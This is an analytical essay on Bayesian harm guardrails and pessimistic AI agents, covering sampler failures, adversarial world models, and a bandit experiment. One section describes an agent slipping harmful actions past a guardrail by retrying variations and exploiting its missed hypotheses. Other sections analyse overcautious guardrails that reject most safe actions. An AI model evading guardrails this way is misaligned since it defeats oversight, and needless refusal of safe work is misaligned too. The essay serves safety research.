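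*Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a large comparison of sampling methods, explains that every measure based on the sampler's own draws is less sensitive to such omissions. The forward KL divergence averages over the real posterior instead, and it is infinite if the sampler gives D no probability. But it can still be small when the sampler gives D almost none. At a probability of 0.0002, the forward divergence is only about 0.07 nats, although the sampler draws D a hundred times less often than it should. Calculating the forward divergence also requires draws from the exact posterior, which would make the sampler unnecessary.

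Another test compares the sampler's total with an independent one. A system can multiply a hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood without knowing the rest of the class, and the sampler's draws yield an estimate of the sum of these products over the hypotheses it can reach. With D missing, that estimate is 2% below the full sum, so an accurate, independent figure for the full sum would reveal the gap. For a missing hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, however, the figure would have to be accurate to better than one part in a million. Calculating it also requires accounting for the hypotheses that the sampler missed.

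Xu argues that finding evidence of missing probability takes less computation than correcting it. His check starts many separate searches from random points, estimates the weight around each peak they reach, and compares this with where the sampler's draws fall. In his tests, it estimated the missing share to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. But it can't certify that nothing is missing, and Xu proves that no method with a finite number of queries can, because another peak could lie far from every point queried. In one case, 32 searches found only four of the eight clusters. The first quarter of those searches had already found the same four, so the list passed the check as complete, and the estimate of the missing share was off by 0.29. The method also needs smooth functions with slopes the searches can follow, which a collection of computer programs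 doesn't provide.

### Networks that learn to sample

Nobody can sample exactly from the posterior over a very large class of hypotheses, so a practical system would need to approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the traditional method, moves step by step from one hypothesis to a similar one. In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues reject it as potentially slow and inaccurate, in part because it has trouble moving between groups of good hypotheses. They prefer an amortized sampler, a neural network that does most of the computation during training and can then propose hypotheses quickly.

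Their main candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object in steps, such as a molecule atom by atom or a theory word by word, and training adjusts the probability of each step. The aim is to produce every object with a probability proportional to a given score. For hypotheses the score is the prior weight times the likelihood. If there is only one way to build each hypothesis, the training condition is

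estimated total score × probability of building the hypothesis = prior weight × likelihood

Suppose D's score is 0.0002 and the total is 0.01. The network then has to build D with probability 0.02. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side. If this loss is zero for every hypothesis, the network samples from the exact posterior.

However, training measures the loss only on the hypotheses it tries. Suppose it tries only those the network builds, and the network builds D with probability 0.0002. The left side is then a hundred times too small, which gives D a loss of about 21. But D comes up so rarely that it adds only about 0.004 to the average loss. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues explain in *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) that the learning signal from a hard-to-reach region shrinks in proportion to how rarely training visits it. Training can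 therefore appear to have finished when the network has hardly learned about D.

Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, show how severe this can be with a chain of about a hundred states. At each state the network either stops or moves on. Stopping at either end scores 101, and stopping anywhere in between scores 1, so an exact sampler would stop at the far end about a third of the time and would almost certainly reach it within a dozen draws. The network, which at first had only a 0.5<sup>100</sup> chance of getting there, didn't reach it until about the 190,000th attempt. Two standard ways of adding randomness to the search did not solve the problem.

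*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups of samplers on a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 optimal designs. Each group of 64 networks built 262 million designs.

| How the 64 networks trained | Share of the 1,024 optima found |
|---|---|
| As copies that share every update | 20% |
| Independently | 31% |
| With a learned division of the space, exchanging examples | 39% |

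The space has only 2<sup>20</sup> designs, about a million, so a laptop could search it completely, and the budget was enough to check every design 250 times. Because the penalties differ between designs, the optima do not all have the same score, and even an exact sampler would draw some of them less often than others. Even so, the best method found fewer than half of the optima.

*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that samplers built on language models tend to produce outputs that share nearly identical openings and are systematically too short or too long. A system that writes theories as sentences might then produce a hundred theories that all begin by assuming the camera works. The length bias would also distort a simplicity prior, which depends on length.

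Each of these papers tests its own remedy on problems where ordinary training struggles. The results therefore show that a sampler can miss something important on small problems with known answers, but not how often a typical sampler does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the Scientist AI proposal that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

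The sampler's error is hard to measure. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) bounds the gap between the sampler and its target, but the bounds depend on the largest error over every possible sequence of steps, which makes them impractical in many cases. The sampler can be compared directly with the exact posterior only for small hypothesis classes. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs (diagrams of which variables directly affect which others) for five variables, and about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> for ten.

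### Training that looks for what is missing

Dall'Antonia and colleagues train a second network on the part of the target that the first missed, and then, if necessary, a third. In the example, once the first network samples A, B and C correctly, only D remains, so the second network will learn to produce only D if its training reaches it. On a grid where the high scores formed two rings, the first network learned the inner ring and stopped improving, and the second learned the outer one. Each additional network takes more computation to train, because training it generally requires samples from all the earlier ones.

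Malek and colleagues also use a second network, but reward it for finding places where the first has a high loss. The first then trains on a mixture of its own examples and the second network's. On one difficult sequence task, this method found over 40 times as many distinct valid solutions. Both methods redirect training towards neglected regions, but neither can learn about a region before reaching it.

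Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look next, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it cannot overlook any of them. This precaution is sensible because the system can calculate the weight of a listed theory directly, without waiting for the sampler to draw it, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody has written about.

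### Aiming the search at harm

A guardrail can sample from a distribution that produces dangerous hypotheses more often than their weights would, then calculate each one's real weight to check whether it is plausible. This works because the guardrail doesn't use how often each hypothesis comes up.

The system can flatten the posterior. At a temperature of 2, it samples each hypothesis in proportion to the square root of its posterior weight, which narrows the gap between common and rare hypotheses. Alternatively, it can sample in proportion to posterior weight times probability of harm.

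| Sampling distribution | A | B | C | D | Samples for a 99% chance of drawing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 228 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 54 |
| Weight × harm | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 15 |

Flattening works with four hypotheses but can make D harder to find in a huge class. Suppose the class also contains a trillion hypotheses with a weight of 10<sup>−14</sup> each. Their combined weight is only 0.01, so they hardly affect ordinary sampling. But flattening takes the square root of each weight, which raises theirs to 10<sup>−7</sup> each and 100,000 in total, compared with 0.14 for D. D's share falls to about 1.4 in a million, and finding it takes about 3.3 million samples instead of 228. The problem can be worse with a simplicity prior over all programs. At a temperature of 2, each extra bit reduces a program's weight by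 a factor of only 1.4 but roughly doubles the number of programs. The total weight is then infinite, so the weights can't be normalized into a probability distribution.

Sampling by weight times harm avoids this as long as the negligible hypotheses predict little harm. It helps most when nearly every hypothesis predicts that the action is safe. If the average probability of harm is 0.0001, a hypothesis that predicts certain harm and has a weight of one in a million makes up 1% of the new distribution. The system then needs 459 samples for a 99% chance of finding it, instead of 4.6 million. A guardrail most needs a warning in this situation because the average alone would not give one.

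The drawback is that the target changes with every action, so the network would have to take the action as an input and learn where the harmful hypotheses are for each one, including actions unlike any in its training. The samples in the table also depend on the network learning this distribution exactly, but a GFlowNet can miss D under a harm-weighted target just as it can under the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues propose searching for a cautious theory by sampling at a low temperature, or one that falls gradually. This concentrates the samples on the highest peaks. If the target is weight times harm, the highest peak is C, with a product of 0.032 against 0.018 for D. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the products, C's share rises to about 0.68 and D's falls to 0.22. That suits the i.i.d. bound, which uses the hypothesis with the largest product. The general bound depends on the highest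 probability of harm among the plausible hypotheses, so a search for it should ignore differences in weight between hypotheses that pass the cut-off.

### An adversary with a loss budget

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes how to train an adversary to search directly for a plausible but unfavourable world model. The adversary's loss measures how badly its model fits the agent's observations and rewards, and it may exceed the best available model's loss only by a set amount. Within that limit, training pushes the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model and learns to avoid whatever earns low reward there.

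If the loss is the negative logarithm of prior weight times likelihood, a loss budget is a cut-off relative to the best hypothesis. D has 1/35 of A's weight, so its loss is higher by ln 35, or about 3.6 nats. A budget of 3.6 nats lets the adversary use D, while a budget of 3 limits it to A, B and C.

In Cohen's example, the designers supply training data in which every lie has earned the agent a minimal reward. The most accurate model may be one that punishes only the lies people recognize. But the adversary can choose a model that punishes every lie, since this also fits the data and gives the agent less reward. Cohen adds that the agent can try subtle lies inside the adversary's model and learn from the punishment, so they are no longer new to it when it acts in the real world. This advantage depends on the adversary's model treating a subtle new lie as a lie.

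A loss budget is also hard to set for a large neural network. Developers normally measure average loss per observation, and a total budget of 3.6 nats over a million observations allows less than four millionths of a nat per observation. A more convenient allowance of 0.001 nats per observation adds up to 1,000 nats. The adversary could then use models with as little as 10<sup>−434</sup> times the weight of the best one, and almost any imaginable disaster would count as plausible.

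The adversary may also fail to find a dangerous model that is within its budget. The agent would then see a high reward and conclude that its plan is safe, as it would if no such model existed. Even if the adversary finds one, it has to keep searching, because the agent can switch to a plan that gets a high reward under that model but a low reward under another plausible one. The two must train in turns, and Cohen's post contains no experiment and no proof that this process converges to the true worst case.

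### Why the most accurate model is not enough

A search that finds the true hypothesis is enough to preserve the harm bounds, but Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem also requires the search to find the event-penalty model. That model is the source of their agent's caution about an unprecedented event.

A search for accurate hypotheses does not favor the penalty model, which fits the past no better than the true hypothesis and is longer. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 and the event takes ten extra bits to describe, the penalty model's weight is about 0.0005, and exact sampling needs about 9,400 draws to find it with 99% probability. An event of 30 bits requires about ten billion draws, and one of 100 bits about 10<sup>31</sup>. An agent that found only the true hypothesis would predict everything correctly and would maximize reward without special caution about new events. That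 might be safe if the reward perfectly measured what people want, but the theorem is meant for cases where nobody can be sure that it does.

Designers could construct the hypotheses that the sampler misses by taking each hypothesis the search does find and adding a penalty for every event with a short description. The number of descriptions grows quickly with length, from 1,024 at exactly ten bits to about a billion at 30. For a particular action, they would need to find only one short program that recognizes something the action would cause for the first time. No general method can find the shortest such program, and if the search misses a short one, the agent treats the action as familiar. A harm-weighted sampler or an adversary might learn to produce these penalties, but only if its hypotheses can represent reward ending suddenly after a long normal record.

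### Errors that an agent can exploit

A system can find the right hypothesis and still give it the wrong weight, because it may have to approximate the likelihood of a detailed theory. In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with limited computation tends to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to evaluate. An underestimate of 1% per observation reduces a theory's weight by a factor of about 23,000 after a thousand observations. The posterior floor doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the exact weight, not the calculated one.

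Bengio and colleagues propose confidence intervals to handle errors in the details of known theories, but these intervals don't account for theories that the search has missed. If the estimated probability of harm is 0.08 and the interval reaches 0.11, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 should reject the action. They also suggest that the system spend more time on difficult questions, generating explanations and arguments that might correct its first answer.

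The agent that proposes the actions can make these errors much more dangerous by retrying after each rejection. Suppose D is true, the guardrail's threshold is 0.5, and each check uses 228 new draws. A single harmful proposal then has a 1% chance of passing. If the agent keeps proposing small variations, the chance that at least one passes is about 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. The agent doesn't need to understand the guardrail to do this. Extra proposals would not help it if the guardrail used the exact posterior.

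A modest increase in samples can offset the risk that builds up over repeated attempts. Using 570 draws per check instead of 228 brings the total risk over 1,000 attempts back to about 1%. The guardrail should also store every plausible hypothesis it has found, so that it cannot miss D again after drawing it once. But neither measure helps if the sampler consistently misses the same hypotheses. An agent that trains against the guardrail will tend to find the actions that only those hypotheses would identify as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar effect in planning, where a system that optimizes within an overconfident model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

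Errors in the individual estimates can also make a guardrail too strict, because the maximum picks out the largest overestimate. Suppose a hundred plausible hypotheses all give an action a probability of harm of 0.05, and each estimate has an independent error of typically 0.02. The highest estimate will then average about 0.10, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would reject the action nearly half the time, even though the probability of harm is below the threshold under every hypothesis.

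## What caution costs, in theory and in experiments

A guardrail that could list every plausible hypothesis and calculate its weight and probability of harm exactly might still reject almost every action. Past observations can't refute hypotheses that predict disaster from harmless but untried actions, so only their extra length can keep them out of the plausible set.

The length of an event's description has little to do with how dangerous the event is. A cut-off low enough to guard against a catastrophe that takes 30 bits to describe also blocks the harmless first-time events with descriptions of that length. There are about a billion 30-bit descriptions. If one in a million of them referred to a catastrophe, the agent would avoid about a thousand catastrophes and refuse about a billion harmless things, some of them valuable.

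### How long the agent might defer

Cohen worries that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor. Rohin Shah had a similar doubt and compared pessimism with impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much, even if the change is good. He was unsure whether a method that ignores what people value could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

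Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of deferring goes to zero for any β below one, so it doesn't defer forever. But the theorem sets no time limit, and a rough calculation shows how long the wait could be.

A model can match the true hypothesis except that it predicts all reward will end at the current step, whatever anyone does. It has made no wrong predictions yet, so its weight relative to the true hypothesis depends only on the extra bits needed to encode the step number. Ebtekar and Cohen use a code that writes a number n in roughly log<sub>2</sub> n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or about 17 bits for step 1,000. While this model is in the plausible set, every policy has a pessimistic value of zero, so the mentor has to act. The next reward refutes the model, but a similar model for the following step replaces it.

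The table assumes that the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.5 and that β is just high enough for a 1% failure probability.

| Extra bits needed to describe the event | 1 − β | Steps before the agent can act | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | about 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | about 150 million | almost 5 years |
| 100 | 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> | about 10<sup>28</sup> | over 10<sup>20</sup> years |

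These figures leave out a fixed overhead for the program that counts the steps. Ten bits of overhead would shorten the waits by a factor of about 100 to 1,000, which would make the wait in the second row manageable but not the one in the third. Each extra bit of protection roughly doubles the wait.

The agent may also start deferring again after it has stopped. It may do so at step 1,000,000,000,000, for example, because that number is easy to describe as a power of ten. Ebtekar and Cohen cite the 2020 paper's point that, with a prior over all programs, confidence in a statement about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future typically grows much sooner, and Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on deferral relies on this.

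Cohen argues informally that a much lower β would be enough in practice. This would make the agent less pessimistic and shorten the wait, but the theorem would no longer guarantee safety at the 1% level.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their harm guardrails on a bandit, a simplified decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions called arms. Their bandit has ten arms and explodes when the reward is too high.

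Each arm has ten binary features, which the agent can see. At the start of an episode, the simulation randomly draws each arm's features and a hidden list of the features that earn reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features on that list, and individual rewards vary around this mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's hypotheses are the 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible lists, which all start with equal weight. The agent updates the weights after every reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward, so it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an arm as one whose expected reward is 2 lower.

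An arm explodes when its reward exceeds a threshold E, which counts as harm and ends the episode. Bengio and colleagues set E to an estimate of the expected highest mean reward among the arms. Averaged over all episodes, this comes to about 4.1. At that threshold, an arm with a mean of 2 explodes on 1.7% of pulls, one with a mean of 3 on 13%, one with a mean of 4 on 45%, and one with a mean of 5 on 81%.

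An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with different values of the rejection threshold C. One of the four "cheats" by using the true probability of harm, which no real guardrail could know. The other three use the posterior average, the worst case over the plausible set, and the product of weight and harm. The paper plots deaths and rewards as curves, which show the following pattern:

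| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | near zero at low C, high at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with the posterior average at larger C |
| Posterior average | zero at low C, frequent at larger C | generally lower than with the true probability at larger C |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | frequent | rises with the extra risk up to a point, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 because of early deaths |
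| Plausible set, middling α | close to the posterior average | close to the posterior average |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | few | low, even at larger C |
| Product rule | few | low |

The experiment shows that changing α can take the guardrail from reckless to so cautious that the agent can barely act, but not that the worst-case rule gives a better trade-off between deaths and reward than ordinary averaging. At intermediate values of α, the worst-case rule sometimes did worse than the posterior average on both measures, and sometimes better on both.

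The arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to explode, so some of the lost reward comes from avoiding real danger rather than from too much caution. Bengio and colleagues designed the bandit this way to imitate cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Comparison with the cheating guardrail is more informative than reward alone, because that guardrail loses reward only where the true risk exceeds C.

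### Why the guaranteed setting rejects so much

The design of the bandit makes it possible to calculate what each guardrail does on the first step, before the agent has any data. With E at 4.1 and C at 0.1, the figures are:

| Guardrail | Arms it allows | Share of all arms | Chance that it rejects all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | at most two features that pay | 53% | 2.6% |
| Posterior average | at most four features | 38% | 0.9% |
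| Worst case over all 1,024 hypotheses | at most two features | 5.5% | 57% |

In the worst case, every feature of an arm adds 1 to its mean reward, so the guardrail has to treat an arm with five features as if its mean were 5. More than half of all arms are safe enough, but the guardrail allows only about one in eighteen. It ends 57% of episodes before the first pull, and 90% if C is 0.01.

The guarantee requires this at the start. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so α must be below about 0.00005 for the estimate to be high enough with 95% probability. Any α below about 0.001 keeps all 1,024 hypotheses in the plausible set on the first step. The product rule gives the same result because the weights are all equal, so the hypothesis that predicts the most harm has the largest product. This probably explains much of why Bengio and colleagues found the product rule about as conservative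 as a low α.

Playing the permitted arms may not help much. Suppose the only permitted arm has features 1 and 2. The agent learns nothing about features 3 to 10, however often it pulls that arm. The guardrail therefore keeps rejecting another arm with features 2 to 6, even if none of those features gives a reward. Hypotheses in which at least four of them do still fit every observed reward as well as the true hypothesis does.

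A high α causes the opposite failure. The second-ranked hypothesis can never have more than half of the combined weight of the top two, so if α is above 0.5, the plausible set contains only one hypothesis. The guardrail's "worst case" is then just its most probable hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues measured the effect in another 10,000 episodes, in which the agent chose arms uniformly, with rejections and deaths turned off. With a large α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. This is a weak test, because the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024. The good overall record came from safer arms; for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

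A likely reason is that an arm is dangerous when unusually many of its features yield reward. An estimate of that number based on little data tends to be closer to the typical value, so it is too low for dangerous arms and too high for safe ones. Measuring how often the guardrail errs on the safe side would miss this problem, because the underestimates are mostly for dangerous arms, where they matter.

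The threshold E also affects the results. In the first version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues set E to the mean reward of the best arm in each episode, so that arm always had a 50% chance of exploding. An α near 1 then led to early deaths and little reward, and the posterior average did only slightly worse than the cheating guardrail. In the published version, some extra risk increased the reward. Neither version gives a general rule for choosing α.

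### What the bandit leaves out

One co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues calls it "basically maths plus some toy experiments". The bandit experiment leaves out most of what would make a real guardrail difficult. Its designers know the exact prior weight of the true hypothesis, so they can calculate a safe α. The agent chooses arms for their expected reward and doesn't look for ways to get past the guardrail. Harm also depends on the reward in the same way under every hypothesis, so nobody has to work out what counts as harm.

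The class also has no hypothesis in which an arm works normally a hundred times and then fails, because in every hypothesis each feature adds either 0 or 1 to the reward. A class broad enough for the real world would contain many such hypotheses, and they would cause more false alarms. The bandit experiment therefore probably understates how much a guaranteed guardrail would reject, at least before it had much data.

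The cautious guardrail is close to useless in the bandit, even though the calculation is exact and the hypothesis class includes the true hypothesis. These two conditions are therefore not enough to make the guarantee practical.

### What a mentor would have to do

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as their first open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This could work well in the bandit. Suppose an arm has five features, only one of which adds to the reward, and α is 0.00005. If the rewards equal their average, three pulls by a mentor are enough to remove every hypothesis under which the arm exceeds a threshold of 0.1. The mentor has only about a 0.3% risk of causing an explosion.

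A demonstration can also clear other arms. If a mentor shows that features 2 to 6 don't yield reward, the guardrail can apply this to every arm with those features. False alarms are much easier to refute when the hypotheses share structure than when each untried action has its own penalty.

But the more dangerous an arm is, the more dangerous it is to demonstrate. If two of the five features add reward, the arm is still safe enough for the guardrail to allow, but the mentor must first demonstrate it about nine times, with a 14% chance of an explosion. If four features add reward, three pulls have an 84% chance of causing an explosion. A mentor who tried arms at random would cause an explosion on about one in six first pulls. The mentor must therefore already know roughly which arms are safe, information the guardrail doesn't have.

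Ebtekar and Cohen argue that their design requires less of people than an earlier method in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until an AI overseer learns to take over. The human overseer has to recognize a catastrophe in advance, while a mentor only has to know one safe action. This is an advantage for safety, but the mentor has to do more for the agent to be useful. A mentor who always chooses the same safe action never gives the agent evidence against its false alarms about other actions, so the agent would be safe but able to do very little.

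The mentor also has to be available. In a toy example, Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator asked for help on about 1.5% of its steps, which a person could probably manage, but the demonstrator was always present. A system that works at night or much faster than a person can't rely on having a human demonstrator always available. Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be a trusted AI policy, which would be quicker, but then someone has to show that this policy is safe.

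### New things worth doing

A mentor can demonstrate only what they are willing to try, so the agent may miss benefits that nobody has thought of. Shah mentions an agent that assumes the worst about a lava tile it has never seen before and so avoids it. If the new tile were a charging station, the agent would avoid that too. Ebtekar and Cohen note that some recent methods are optimistic about opportunities and pessimistic about dangers, but need further assumptions about the environment to tell the two apart.

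The loss may be smaller for new examples of a familiar kind. Suppose a chemistry agent wants to make a molecule that takes 100 bits to describe, and its cut-off allows only penalties that can be described in up to 30 bits. A penalty on this particular molecule is then too complex to count as plausible. A penalty on making any new molecule could be short enough, but once the mentor has made one, doing so is no longer unprecedented. The agent could then make many new molecules without further permission.

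The agent could also make a poisonous gas, unless a short program can recognize poison. If a world model already represents toxicity, "making the first lethal gas" might take few extra bits to describe, in which case the agent would avoid doing it. Without such a model, the same leniency that makes the agent useful also allows it to make the gas.

### Worrying about fewer things

Cohen's suggestion of being pessimistic only about chosen questions would not help the bandit guardrail, which is already pessimistic only about the probability of harm. It still rejects most of the safe arms, because its false alarms are about that same probability.

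Choosing the questions also gives up protection against dangers nobody thought to include. For lying, *Safety cases for Pessimism* relies on a dataset of truths and lies, which people can produce because lies are common and mostly survivable. Nobody could collect a similar dataset for an unprecedented catastrophe.

Cohen also replies that an overly cautious system fails gracefully. This is true in the bandit, where a guardrail that rejects everything ends the episode without an explosion, but it is less true when stopping is itself risky. Suppose a guardrail for a medical ventilator has a threshold of 0.1 and estimates the probability of harm at 0.2 for changing the airflow and 0.3 for leaving it alone. Both options exceed the threshold, but if the system responds by doing nothing, it takes the one it estimates is more likely to cause harm.

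Designers can avoid this by treating inaction as an action and choosing the option with the lowest bound when all of them fail. But the bounds are worst cases, and the most dangerous option may not have the loosest bound. If a false alarm raises the airflow change's estimate to 0.4, the system leaves the airflow alone, and the patient is harmed as a result.

### Cheaper forms of pessimism

Some methods apply pessimism without a posterior over world models. *Safety cases for Pessimism* reports that theoretical and empirical work has found that pessimism makes policies robust when conditions change. This work is relevant to whether caution can be useful in practice, but it doesn't test the guarantees for pessimistic Bayesian agents, because those methods take the worst case over different things.

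Ebtekar and Cohen mention one of these methods, from work by Coste and colleagues, which maximizes the lowest score among an ensemble of reward models. A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict how people would rate an output, so that another system can train to earn high ratings. A system that trains hard enough against only one reward model may find outputs that the model overrates.

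This resembles the pessimistic agent's set of plausible world models, but the members are chosen much less carefully. A reward model scores outputs and doesn't have to predict what happens in the world afterwards. Training several networks also doesn't produce every hypothesis above a plausibility cut-off, or ensure that any of the networks is right.

Shared errors are the main danger. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases, so the lowest score usually exposes the problem. If half of that 10% comes from a flaw in the training data that affects all the models, they all overrate the answer in 5% of cases. Adding fifty more models trained on the same data would hardly change this.

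Random errors also make the minimum too low, just as they make a guardrail's maximum too high. If five scores vary independently around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest is on average about 0.23 too low. The networks' scores are likely to differ more for unfamiliar answers, so the system will tend to choose familiar ones even when an unfamiliar one is better. The harm guardrail has a more severe version of this problem.

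In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new until training is over. A common form of pessimism here is to lower the estimated value of actions with few records. Suppose one treatment has 10,000 records with an average result of 0.50, another has four records with an average of 0.80, and individual results have a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.49 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the familiar treatment.

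This kind of caution fades with ordinary data, unlike that of Cohen and Hutter's agent. After 100 records with the same average, the second treatment scores 0.72 and wins. The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble past ones, so it includes no hypothesis in which the treatment works a hundred times and then fails the next time. This assumption makes the method much more useful on familiar problems but leaves it without protection against unprecedented events.

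Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, also applied a Bayesian safety limit to a real problem, military security assessments from the Vietnam War. Their limit is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that something goes wrong, so each hypothesis counts in proportion to its weight, as in the posterior average.
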